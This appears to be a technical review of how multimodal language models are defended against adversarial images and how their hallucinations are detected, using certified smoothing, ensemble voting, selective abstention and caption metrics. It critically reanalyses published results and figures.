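Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so Seferis and colleagues add a second model as a judge to sort the answers into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a fixed list of robot actions, or groups of answers with the same meaning.

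Their experiments use the first option. They gave LLaVA 1.6 requests it should refuse, along with an image, and added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image. Another language model, Gemma 2, judged whether each reply was harmful. A certificate here means that no change to the image within the radius can turn a "harmless" majority into a "harmful" one. It does not cover whether the model describes the image correctly.

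With 100 copies, the average radius was roughly 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and 50% of the radius with 10,000. The ratios for unanimous votes in the table are almost the same, which means that much of this loss comes from the statistics of small samples. The table also gives an upper limit of about 1.6 for any radius in the experiment.

Certified accuracy is the share of requests for which the vote is correct and the radius is at least a given size. Using 80 to 100 copies lowered it by around 10% compared with using 1,000, and by about 15% compared with 10,000. On four Nvidia A100 processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. These figures don't measure how much the noise itself lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, and a standard deviation of half the full brightness range is a lot of noise.

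Seferis and colleagues also prove that a judge with an error rate below 50% cannot make the certificate too generous. The proof assumes that the judge mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones at the same rate as the reverse. If a judge instead mistook 10% of harmful replies for harmless ones and never made the opposite error, it would count 50.5% of replies as harmless when 45% were. The certificate would then hold for the judge's verdicts but not for the replies themselves.

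Two other designs certify something closer to how the model interprets an image. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to questions about medical images and certifies the most likely final answer, which avoids having to compare whole explanations. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead smooths the output of the image encoder. It guarantees that the features of the original and attacked images keep a minimum cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Several tasks that share an encoder can use this guarantee, but it doesn't guarantee the final answer, since a small change in the features could still alter it when two answers are nearly tied.

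These methods leave the text unchanged, while a real attacker may alter both inputs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for filters that look for harmful combinations of image and text, such as a meme whose picture and caption are each harmless alone. The paper shows that separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee robustness when both change. For example, the worst permitted image change might lower the share of "unsafe" votes from 90% to 60%, and the worst text change might do the same. Each change alone leaves a majority, but the two together could remove it. The paper's method computes the worst joint case and returns the image radius that is still certified for a given amount of text change.

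Their filter also uses a threshold well below 50%. For image changes alone, a threshold τ gives a radius of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Lowering τ from 50% to 10% doubles the earlier radius from 0.32 to 0.64. It probably also causes more false alarms, since the filter then flags any input that looks unsafe in more than a tenth of its noisy copies.

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certification is best suited to individual perception components and remains difficult for a whole system that merges inputs and writes text token by token. The methods above are consistent with this, since each certifies a class, a short answer or a set of features, and none guarantees that a caption is free of invented objects.

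### Joining a robust image encoder with CLIP

Researchers can also combine models before the language model writes anything. Malik and colleagues connected two image encoders to LLaVA's language model and trained the combination with full fine-tuning. The language model receives information from both encoders, so there is no vote.

They joined CLIP with AdvXL-H or AdvXL-G, two encoders already trained on crafted images. In a separate experiment, they used a related encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, on its own. They then trained the language model and the projection module on crafted images paired with correct answers, a method called adversarial training.

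The table shows mean POPE F1 score on unaltered images, and average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks (VQAv2, VizWiz and OKVQA) before and after crafted changes to the images of up to 8 steps.

| Image encoder | POPE F1 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.4 | 57.8% | 17.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.0 | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| AdvXL-H and CLIP | 86.7 | 58.6% | 16.7% |
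| AdvXL-G | 82.4 | 53.6% | 32.1% |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 86.3 | 57.8% | 15.9% |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 81.3 | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 83.4 | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training | 84.8 | 53.8% | 38.6% |

The paper reports that joining a robust encoder with CLIP consistently improves hallucination control, but this holds only in comparison with the robust encoder alone, where AdvXL-H gained 4.7 points. Compared with CLIP alone, one combination scored 0.3 points higher and the other 0.1 lower, so the joined models mostly recovered CLIP's existing performance. Joining can also lower the better encoder's score. AdvXL-H fell from 82.0 to 77.9 when paired with FARE, a version of CLIP further trained on crafted images.

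On images made to mislead, both models combining CLIP with another encoder did slightly worse than CLIP alone. Malik and colleagues conclude that the weakest encoder limits the whole model's robustness. One likely reason is that the language model was trained on ordinary images, where CLIP's features are more useful, so it relies on them even when an attacker has corrupted them. Combining two robust encoders was not clearly better than using AdvXL-G alone.

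Adversarial training did better than the joined models against attacks, though most of its advantage came from the robust encoder it started with. The training itself raised scores by 1.7 points on crafted images and lowered them by 2.4 points on unaltered ones. The gain was larger under the stronger attack, where average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. The models in the last two rows of the table had a lighter form of fine-tuning, but CLIP scored only 14.5% on crafted images with that method, so the difference in training does not explain the gap.

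How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the image encoder it starts from. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.6% to 36.6%, and the stronger attack still reduced accuracy to zero.

### Separate models and random noise

A vote among separate models might resist attacks better than joined encoders, because if an image misleads one model, the others can outvote it. Malik and colleagues did not test such a vote, but they tested whether images crafted against one model also mislead others. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 with image changes of up to 8 steps. All four models use the same language model.

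| Image crafted against | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 75.7% | 66.7% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| FARE | 44.5% | 22.6% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| AdvXL-H | 73.5% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 62.4% |
| AdvXL-G | 70.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 35.3% |

Most images crafted against one image encoder did little harm to models with a different encoder. The main exception was images crafted against FARE, which also misled CLIP, the encoder FARE derives from. For this kind of error, varying the image encoder seems to matter more than varying the language model. A vote among models with unrelated encoders could help against an attack on one of them, but the table does not cover attacks on all the members at once.

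Gao and colleagues object that voting methods such as Dropout Decoding need repeated computation and lose accuracy on clean images. They are right about the computation, but the loss of accuracy is less clear, since Dropout Decoding slightly reduced hallucination on ordinary images in tests by Fang and colleagues.

A defence that needs less computation is to add random noise to the image once, without a vote. With LLaVA and ordinary CLIP, this raised accuracy on crafted images from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The noise seems to disrupt the crafted pattern more than the picture. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and original images rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

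The defence still worked when the attacker planned for noise. But Malik and colleagues caution that it does not hold against attackers who know the full system and adapt to the defence, and unlike randomised smoothing, it comes with no guarantee.

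## Can disagreement show which answers not to trust?

Selective answering treats disagreement as a warning that an answer may be wrong. The system answers if its members agree, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. A majority vote, by contrast, returns an answer even when the members split two to one. Selective answering works for both input ensembles and model ensembles, and it needs only black-box access.

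Two numbers describe such a system, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) gives their standard definitions for models that take images and text. For right-or-wrong answers they are:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Risk and coverage mean little on their own, because a system can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which concerns text models, therefore compares methods by their risk at the same coverage.

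### Three voters who must agree

Suppose three independent voters are each right on 80% of yes/no questions. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. They agree on 52% of the questions, and their answer is right on 0.512/0.52 = 98.5% of those. A majority vote answers every question but is right on only 89.6%. When the voters split, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single voter.

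This figure does not hold when voters share errors. In the right half of the table below, all voters give the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions. On the rest, they err independently, at a rate that keeps each voter's overall accuracy at 80%.

| Voters, all must agree | Coverage, independent errors | Accuracy when they agree | Coverage, some shared errors | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
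| 3 | 52.0% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 99.9% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 10.7% | almost 100% | 37.7% | 73.5% |

When voters share errors, three of them agree more often, so the system looks more reliable even though its risk is nine times as high. Adding voters makes the unanimous answers less accurate, because each extra voter can block a correct answer with a stray mistake, while the shared errors always get through. With ten voters, the unanimous answers are less accurate than a single voter's answers to all the questions. The decline would usually be milder in practice, because real questions vary more in difficulty and the voters would still agree on correct answers to the easy ones.

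### Rewording the question with a small model

An early black-box method for multimodal models comes from Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*. It works in three steps:

1. The main model answers the original question.
2. A small question generator receives the image and that answer, but not the original question. It writes up to five questions that should have the same answer.
3. The main model answers the new questions. The share of answers that match the first one is the consistency score.

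The generator has fewer than 700 million parameters, but the method still separated riskier from safer questions for a main model with 11 billion. The method needs no access to the main model's weights and no labelled questions from the user.

The main results combine consistency with the model's confidence. Within each group of questions, the system answers the questions with the highest confidence scores first and stops when the error rate reaches a limit. The table shows the share of each group that the open model BLIP could answer within that limit on OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge.

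| Highest permitted risk | All questions | Questions with five agreeing rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 19% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 30% | 40% | 65% |
| 40% | 61% | 95% |

The percentages in the last column apply only to the OK-VQA questions with five agreeing rewordings, about 40% of the dataset, so the large improvement they seem to show is misleading. At a risk of 20%, the system could answer 44% of that group, or about 18% of the whole dataset, compared with 25% using confidence alone. At a risk of 30%, the figures for the whole dataset are 26% and 40%. An operator who can see BLIP's confidence would therefore do better to use it without the rewordings.

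For the many services that return only text, though, the useful comparison is with answering every question. BLIP was wrong on about 52% of all OK-VQA questions, and on slightly more than 40% of those where its answers to five rewordings agreed. That is a real reduction, but the risk is still far too high for most purposes.

The method did not help much on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat such models. At a risk of 30%, BLIP could answer 9% of all questions but only 4% of those for which five rewordings got the same answer. At a risk of 40%, the shares were 51% and 53%. Khan and Fu found that many wrong answers on this dataset came with high confidence, and many also seem to have stayed the same when the question was reworded.

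### Why imperfect rewordings can suffice

Many of the generated questions are not rewordings. Given the question "What type of food are the people eating?" and the answer "big sandwich", the generator produced "what is the woman eating?" but also "why are the people hungry?"

Khan and Fu argue that a new question needs only to have the same answer as the original, not the same meaning. They picture the model as an encoder that places each image-question pair at a point in an abstract space, followed by a decoder that assigns an answer to each region. The model is consistent if the new questions fall in the region of the original answer, but if they scatter across regions, its answer probably depended on superficial features of the wording.

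The generator also writes questions as if the first answer were correct. When the researchers gave it a picture of surfers and the answer "unicorns", it produced the question "what animals are in the water?" Such a question could expose a hallucination, because a model that looks at the picture again is unlikely to answer "unicorns" twice. But a model that makes the same mistake on the leading question will appear consistent.

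This design seems poorly suited to yes/no questions. If the model answers "Yes" to the bench question, the generator receives only the photograph and the word "Yes". It might produce a question about whether the woman is holding a phone, and a correct "Yes" to that question would count as support for the answer about the bench. Ordinary paraphrases of the original question avoid this problem.

### Are stable answers more often correct?

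Rosenfeld and colleagues compared accuracy with stability for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. In the table, an answer counts as stable if no change of the given kind altered it.

| Answer stable under | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 78.7% |
| Rewordings | 67% | 85% |
| Translations | 61% | 87% |
| Visual changes | 71% | 88% |
| Visual changes and rewordings | 55% | 89% |
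| All three | 43% | 91% |

Visual stability is the most useful single test here because it has both the highest coverage and the highest accuracy. Judging from the figures, the visually unstable answers were right only about 56% of the time. Many NaturalBench questions have two possible answers, so the unstable answers were not much better than guesses.

Requiring all three kinds of stability adds little. It lowers the risk from 12% to 9% but rejects another 28% of the questions, on which the model was right about 83% of the time. In total, the strictest rule discards half of the model's correct answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the time a person would spend on the rejected questions.

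The stability of some models' answers can also help predict whether another model is correct. The researchers recorded which questions were stable for several small open models and trained a linear classifier on these records to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly. They used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

At a precision of 92%, meaning that 92% of the accepted answers were right, the classifier accepted 40% of Gemini's correct answers. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence kept 21% at the same precision. Since Gemini was right on 82% of the questions, coverage (the share of all answers accepted) was about 36% for the classifier and 19% for confidence. Both methods reduced the risk of a wrong answer from 18% to 8%.

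This lets the operator run the small models locally and pay for only one call to the closed model. It probably works because some questions are hard for most models, which also limits the benefit of voting between models. However, the correlation between two models' visual stability was modest, ranging from 0.11 to 0.35, with the highest value for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

The classifier needs questions for which someone has already checked Gemini's answers, and it may need new labels for new kinds of question. The sample may also be small. If it consisted of the 560 images from the researchers' other Gemini tests, the classifier accepted only about 50 answers in the test, and about four of those were wrong. The researchers mention GPT-4o in connection with this experiment but give the result only for Gemini.

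### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is the usual measure of disagreement for free-text answers. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes the method for text models. A model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups answers that imply each other. "She is talking on a phone" and "She is on a phone call" belong in the same group. "She is talking on a red phone" goes in a separate group because it implies the first answer, but the first answer does not imply that the phone is red.

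Semantic entropy is the same entropy that measures a classifier's confidence, but calculated over groups of answers instead of classes. In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the answers. If six of ten answers describe a phone call, three describe taking a photograph and one describes listening to music, the semantic entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. If all ten describe a phone call in different words, it is zero, whereas treating each wording as a separate answer would give the maximum of 2.30. The system abstains when the semantic entropy exceeds a threshold.

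*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) applies the same idea to altered images. It samples answers from three models on the original medical images and on copies with small rotations, shifts, colour changes and noise. One of its scores, vision-amplified semantic entropy, doubles each group's share of the answers on the original image, subtracts its share on the altered copies, and then computes the entropy. Visual contrastive decoding uses the same formula on tokens instead of groups of answers.

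They measured each score by its AUC, here the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a correct one. A language model with access to the reference answers labeled any medically false answer a hallucination, so the results concern errors in general.

The AUC ranged from about 0.52 to 0.89, depending mainly on the model and the dataset. For Med-Gemma, subtracting the altered copies improved on plain semantic entropy in all 32 comparisons, by up to 0.075. For LLaVA-Med, the difference never exceeded 0.03 and was often negative. Most of the benefit came with the first 10 to 15 answers from each kind of image.

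The researchers also tried grouping answers by the similarity of their embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. This is faster because the software processes each answer once instead of running a language model on every pair. Neither grouping method was better overall.

*VIHD* (2026), another method for medical images, hides part of the visual information and checks how much the answers change. If they hardly change, it combines the answers given with and without the hidden information to reinforce what they share. If they change a lot, it contrasts the two sets of answers.

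### Does altering the image reveal confident mistakes?

If the model strongly prefers a wrong answer, nearly every sample from the same image will contain it, and the entropy will be near zero. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding mild noise to the image could expose such cases. They drew ten answers, each from a different noisy copy, and measured how far apart the resulting groups of answers were in meaning.

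The table shows the AUC on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge.

| Model | Same image, semantic entropy | Noisy copies, semantic entropy | Noisy copies, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

Most of the improvement comes from the noise, which requires only black-box access. The advantage was less consistent on VILP, a dataset whose questions suggest an answer that the image contradicts. For Qwen2.5-VL, plain semantic entropy scored 0.535, close to chance, and the full method scored 0.650. For Gemma 3, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.660 and 0.665.

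The researchers also examined wrong answers on VILP for which Qwen2.5-VL's internal representation of the image showed especially high confidence. Noise raised the semantic entropy of these answers by 0.16 on average. If just one answer in ten differed from the rest, entropy would rise from zero to 0.33, so noise left the entropy of many of these mistakes almost unchanged.

Huy and colleagues argue against rewording the question for this purpose. They ran each model on every combination of reworded question and noisy image and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common wording in a group produced 54% of the group's answers on average, while the most common noisy image produced 39%. They conclude that rewording mostly measures sensitivity to the prompt rather than ambiguity in the image.

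Rewording the prompt can still help decide when to abstain, since an answer that changes with the wording may be unreliable. In tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, answers that stayed the same after rewording were right 85% of the time, compared with 78.7% overall. But visual changes did slightly better there too, so they seem the more sensible place to start.

### How much agreement to require

An operator can require more than a simple majority, such as eight matching answers out of ten. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues studied these thresholds in text-only models. They call accuracy on the answered questions "trust" and the share of questions answered "yield".

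With 50 runs of Llama 3 70B on multiplication problems, stricter thresholds raised trust from 61% to 88%. On longer arithmetic expressions, trust rose from 48% to 65%. On the notes about leaking heart valves, it rose from 70% to 93%, whereas voting without a strict threshold raised accuracy only to 74%. Abstention therefore helped much more than voting, but it left some questions unanswered.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold never raises the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. It makes the remaining answers more trustworthy if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and whether it does so depends on the question. The table shows two yes/no questions with ten independent runs each. The model answers one correctly in 60% of runs and the other in 40%.

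| Matching answers required | Chance of an answer | Trust if 60% of runs are right | Trust if 40% of runs are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| 8 of 10 | 18.0% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

On the harder question, raising the threshold always makes a surviving answer less likely to be right. Unanimity is also very rare in both cases, so thresholds help a dataset mainly by filtering out questions whose answers vary a lot.

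Results with multimodal models differ widely. *SIEVES* (2026) tested abstention based on agreement among five sampled answers. With the model Pixel-Reasoner, this method gave zero coverage at every demanding risk level in the main comparison, presumably because even unanimous answers were wrong too often. It worked particularly well with OpenAI's o3 on V* Bench, where o3 was already very accurate.

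The threshold should therefore come from labelled examples of the intended task. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies this approach to individual claims within an answer. It chooses the most permissive threshold whose risk stays below a target after allowing for chance in the labelled sample. If no threshold qualifies, the system abstains on everything. The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the labelled ones.

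### The hallucination that every run repeats

A model that reports the non-existent bench on every altered copy passes all these tests, because its answers form a single group with a semantic entropy of zero.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the equivalent problem in text models. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse.

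Much of this failure follows from the definition, which covers only wrong answers that show no variation. Some correct answers vary a little, which makes them look more suspicious than the errors and can push the AUC below 0.5. Other signals weakened too, which is more informative. The AUC of a classifier trained on the model's activations fell from 0.86–0.96 on varying errors to 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones. The classifier still detected many self-consistent errors, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

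Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer. Across sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, these errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as the models grew, while errors that varied between answers became much less common. If the same holds for multimodal models, disagreement will catch a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve.

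Checking answers against a different model looks more promising. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. This is compatible with the evidence that models often choose the same wrong option, because that evidence covers only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly. Adding a classifier based on a second model's activations improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test.

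These experiments used questions without images. Multimodal models can also share errors that come from the image or its encoder, so a second model's answer could be less independent than one would infer from the 9.6% figure.

An operator who reviews only the questions on which the system abstains will never see a unanimous error. To estimate how common such errors are, the operator has to check a random sample of accepted answers. If 300 sampled answers contain no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 1%. That estimate applies only while new images and questions are similar to those in the sample.

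## Does voting remove hallucinations or exchange them for omissions?

A vote on captions or medical reports has to work on parts of the text, because whole texts rarely match. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure, in which software splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, deletes those that score too low and merges the rest into a new answer. In claim-level voting, a claim's score is the number of ensemble members that make it, and the claim stays if that number is at least k.

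Suppose five models describe the photograph of the woman on the phone, and their captions contain these claims:

| Claim | In the image? | Models that make it |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is on the phone | yes | 5 |
| She has a handbag | yes | 3 |
| There is a tree | yes | 2 |
| There is a bench | no | 2 |
| She wears a ring | yes | 1 |
| There is a street lamp | no | 1 |

With k = 1, all six claims stay. Raising k to 2 removes the invented street lamp and the real ring, and raising it to 3 removes the invented bench and the real tree. A claim's vote count depends on how noticeable the thing is as well as on whether it is there, so a real detail that few models mention can get as few votes as an unusual invention. A higher k never brings a claim back, so it cannot reduce omissions.

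Voting also needs a rule for findings that a report doesn't mention. In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) sampled several chest X-ray reports from one model and had GPT-4 count how many supported each sentence of a separate report. If a sampled report didn't mention an abnormality, that counted against the abnormality, but leaving out a normal finding such as "the lungs are clear" didn't count against it, because radiologists often omit normal results.

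The method uses a cautious threshold that flags few true sentences. For the model MedVersa, it flagged 28% of the hallucinated sentences, and 73% of the flagged sentences were hallucinated. Deleting the flagged sentences would remove one true sentence for every 2.7 hallucinated ones and leave most of the hallucinations in place.

### Six models and 856 chest X-rays

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured the exchange of hallucinations for omissions with six models on 856 chest X-rays. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, write text, and the sixth, BiomedCLIP, matches images to a list of findings. Software searched the answers for 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and compared the results with labels taken from radiologists' reports.

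The fabrication rate is the share of absent findings that the ensemble reports, and the omission rate is the share of present findings that it misses. The last two columns are estimates based on the label totals, which give about 161 present and 1,039 absent findings per 100 images.

| Votes required | Fabrication rate | Omission rate | Fabricated per 100 images | Missed per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
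| 1 | 32.9% | 12.4% | 342 | 20 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% | 155 | 48 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% | 56 | 86 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% | 8 | 117 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 80.8% | 0 | 130 |
| 6 | 0.0% | 85.1% | 0 | 137 |

Each increase in the voting threshold removes fewer fabricated findings for each true one lost. Going from one vote to two removes almost seven, the next step removes between two and three, and the one after that removes about one and a half. Going from four votes to five loses more true findings than it removes fabricated ones.

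The right balance between hallucinations and omissions depends on the harm each does. Wang and Li point out that a fabricated collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary chest tube, while a missed build-up of fluid could delay drainage. They recommend the ensemble only as a filter before a radiologist's review.

The absence of fabrications at five votes may not hold for free reports. One of the three prompts for each image asked about a specific finding, which was present 79% of the time. The table seems to pool all three prompts, and naming a finding that is usually present could make the models agree on true findings more often than they would unprompted.

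### The baseline behind the 84.8% reduction

The paper's headline result is that an ensemble reduces fabrication by up to 84.8%. This figure compares a weighted vote's fabrication rate of 5.0% with the 32.9% in the first row of the table. That row counts every finding that any of the six models reported, so no single model can have a higher rate. Someone deciding whether to replace one model with an ensemble needs the rates for single models, which the paper does not report by the same measure. It does give error counts for each model, but most of these come from a language model acting as judge, not from the keyword search used for the table.

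The average for a single model can still be worked out from the table. A finding that three models fabricate appears in the rows for one, two and three votes, once for each model. The six fabrication rates therefore add up to the sum of the six models' individual rates, and dividing by six gives an average of 9.0%. The same calculation gives an average omission rate of 55.7%.

| System | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
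|---|---|---|
| Average single model (calculated) | 9.0% | 55.7% |
| At least two votes | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three votes | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| Votes weighted by calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

The best weighted vote reduces fabrication by about 44% compared with the average model, roughly half the headline figure. It also misses slightly fewer findings, so voting does more than exchange fabrications for omissions. Whether the vote beats the best single model is unknown. The models differ greatly. The judge counted 6,143 fabrications and 1,061 omissions for Gemini, compared with 1,794 fabrications and 2,836 omissions for BiomedCLIP.

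### Weighted votes and a smaller ensemble

The calibration weights favour models whose stated confidence is close to their actual accuracy. Gemini gets 39.5% of the total weight and Qwen2-VL 6.2%. A finding needs half of the total, so votes from Gemini and either BiomedCLIP or LLaVA-NeXT are enough. Gemini has the most influence despite producing the most fabrications, because a model can report many false findings and still have stated confidence that matches its accuracy.

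These weights improve on equal votes. Choosing at random between the two-vote and three-vote rules for each finding could achieve the same 9.9% fabrication rate, but the omission rate would be about 42% instead of 35.8%. Wang and Li report an 8.7% improvement in F1 over the three-vote rule. The improvement is 6.8% over the two-vote rule, which has a higher F1 than the three-vote rule.

The other scheme weights each model separately for each finding, based on its past precision and how often it has rejected absent findings. This works only slightly better than giving the three models equal votes.

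Both schemes need labelled images. Wang and Li appear to have set the calibration weights on the same images they used to score the ensemble, which would make those weights look better than they are. They cross-validated the finding weights, setting them on one part of the data and testing them on another, but only 18 images show a fracture, so the weights for rare findings are based on very few examples.

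A subset of three models (BiomedCLIP, Gemini and InternVL2) kept 99.9% of the F1 at half the cost. The paper does not give the subset's fabrication and omission rates, which can differ widely between methods with similar F1 scores. The two-vote rule, with an F1 of 0.527, misses 30% of present findings, while the finding-weighted vote, with an F1 of 0.534, misses 52%. The subset is also one of 20 possible sets of three models from the six, so part of the result may be due to choosing with hindsight.

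Wang and Li also estimate that a perfect choice of model for each finding would reach an F1 of 99.9%. This does not fit their threshold table, where 12.4% of the present findings appear in none of the six models' outputs. Even a perfect choice of model could not recover those findings, which limits F1 to about 93%.

### Voting on what to mark as hallucinated

A committee can also vote on which passages are wrong. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, built one for a competition to mark hallucinated passages in English, French, Italian and Chinese answers about images. Five judges based on multimodal models marked the answers independently, and the committee marked each character that enough judges had flagged. The committee ranked first in three of the four languages.

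The threshold has the opposite effect here because each vote counts against the text. A higher threshold flags less text, so it leaves more hallucinations in place but wrongly flags fewer true passages.

The table shows the average overlap with human annotators across the four languages. Overlap is the number of characters both marked divided by the number either marked. The researchers chose the two-vote threshold on the labelled test split, so the separate challenge set is a fairer check.

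| System | Labelled test split | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 42.6% | not reported |
| At least one vote | 41.1% | not reported |
| At least two votes | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| At least three votes | 42.8% | 45.7% |
| At least four votes | 39.6% | not reported |

Requiring two votes worked better than requiring three in every language on both sets. With three votes required, the committee was barely better than its best judge. A low threshold suits this competition because the reference answers include every passage that at least one of three annotators marked, and 80–86% of the hallucinated characters were marked by only one annotator.

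Requiring three votes instead of two halved the amount of text the committee marked, from about 40,000 to 20,000 of 761,000 characters. The share of the annotators' marks that the committee caught fell from about 30% to 20%, so even the two-vote rule missed most of what people had marked.

Deleting every marked passage would remove some correct information. Ehsan and colleagues found that annotators sometimes marked true statements that were hard to verify from the image, such as a correctly inferred location. The overlap score does not separate missed hallucinations from true text that the committee wrongly marked, so it cannot measure how much correct information this filter would remove.

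### Why shorter captions score better

CHAIR cannot detect omissions in captions because it counts only invented objects. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being invented, 40% of captions with ten objects contain an invention, but only 14% of captions with three objects do. A system could get this improvement by writing shorter captions, without recognizing objects any more accurately.

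Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, trained InstructBLIP with one of two rewards. The first depended only on the share of mentioned objects that were in the image. The second was an F1 score, which also depended on how many of the image's objects the caption mentioned.

| Training reward | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects mentioned |
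|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 27.1% | 71.3% |
| CHAIR only | 14.4% | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| F1 | 17.8% | 6.8% | 70.2% |

The second model has the best CHAIR score, although it leaves out four fifths of the objects in the image. The F1 reward reduced hallucinations nearly as much with almost no loss of real objects, so models do not have to omit more objects to hallucinate less.

A filter that deletes claims can lower the hallucination rate by making captions shorter. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) cuts off a caption at the first sentence that the image does not make sufficiently more likely. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 21.9% to 10.9%, but the average caption also shrank from 3.3 sentences to 1.5. The paper does not report what share of the real objects the captions mentioned.

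Its own data suggest that shortening captions without looking at the image would work about as well. Among sentences that mention objects, 6.7% of first sentences and 10.5% of second sentences mention an invented one. Keeping every first sentence and a random 46% of second sentences would give the same average length, and at most about 11.5% of those captions would contain an invented object. Researchers who test a claim filter should include random shortening as a control.

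Guaranteeing a limit on hallucinations can also mean discarding true claims. *Look Again Before You Abstain* tested object claims from LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions, and 20.6% of those claims were hallucinated. To certify a hallucination rate of at most 10%, the method kept only 34% of the claims. About 79 of every 100 claims were true, so the filter must have discarded at least 45 true claims to remove about 20 false ones. The claim filter that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 has a similar limitation, because its guarantee counts an empty answer as error-free.

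Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR to complement other caption measures. In their tests, combining it with the standard measure METEOR raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.27 to 0.30. But many standard measures, like ROUGE-L, also favour short captions. When Han and colleagues halved the length of LLaVA-1.5's captions, all four standard scores they used went up.

CHAIR scores should therefore appear with the share of real objects mentioned, the average number of objects mentioned and the caption length. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) looks at claims about more than objects and reports the average numbers of hallucinated claims and missing facts per image. An F1 score conveniently summarizes both kinds of error, but a medical user who considers a missed finding worse than a fabricated one needs to see the two rates separately.
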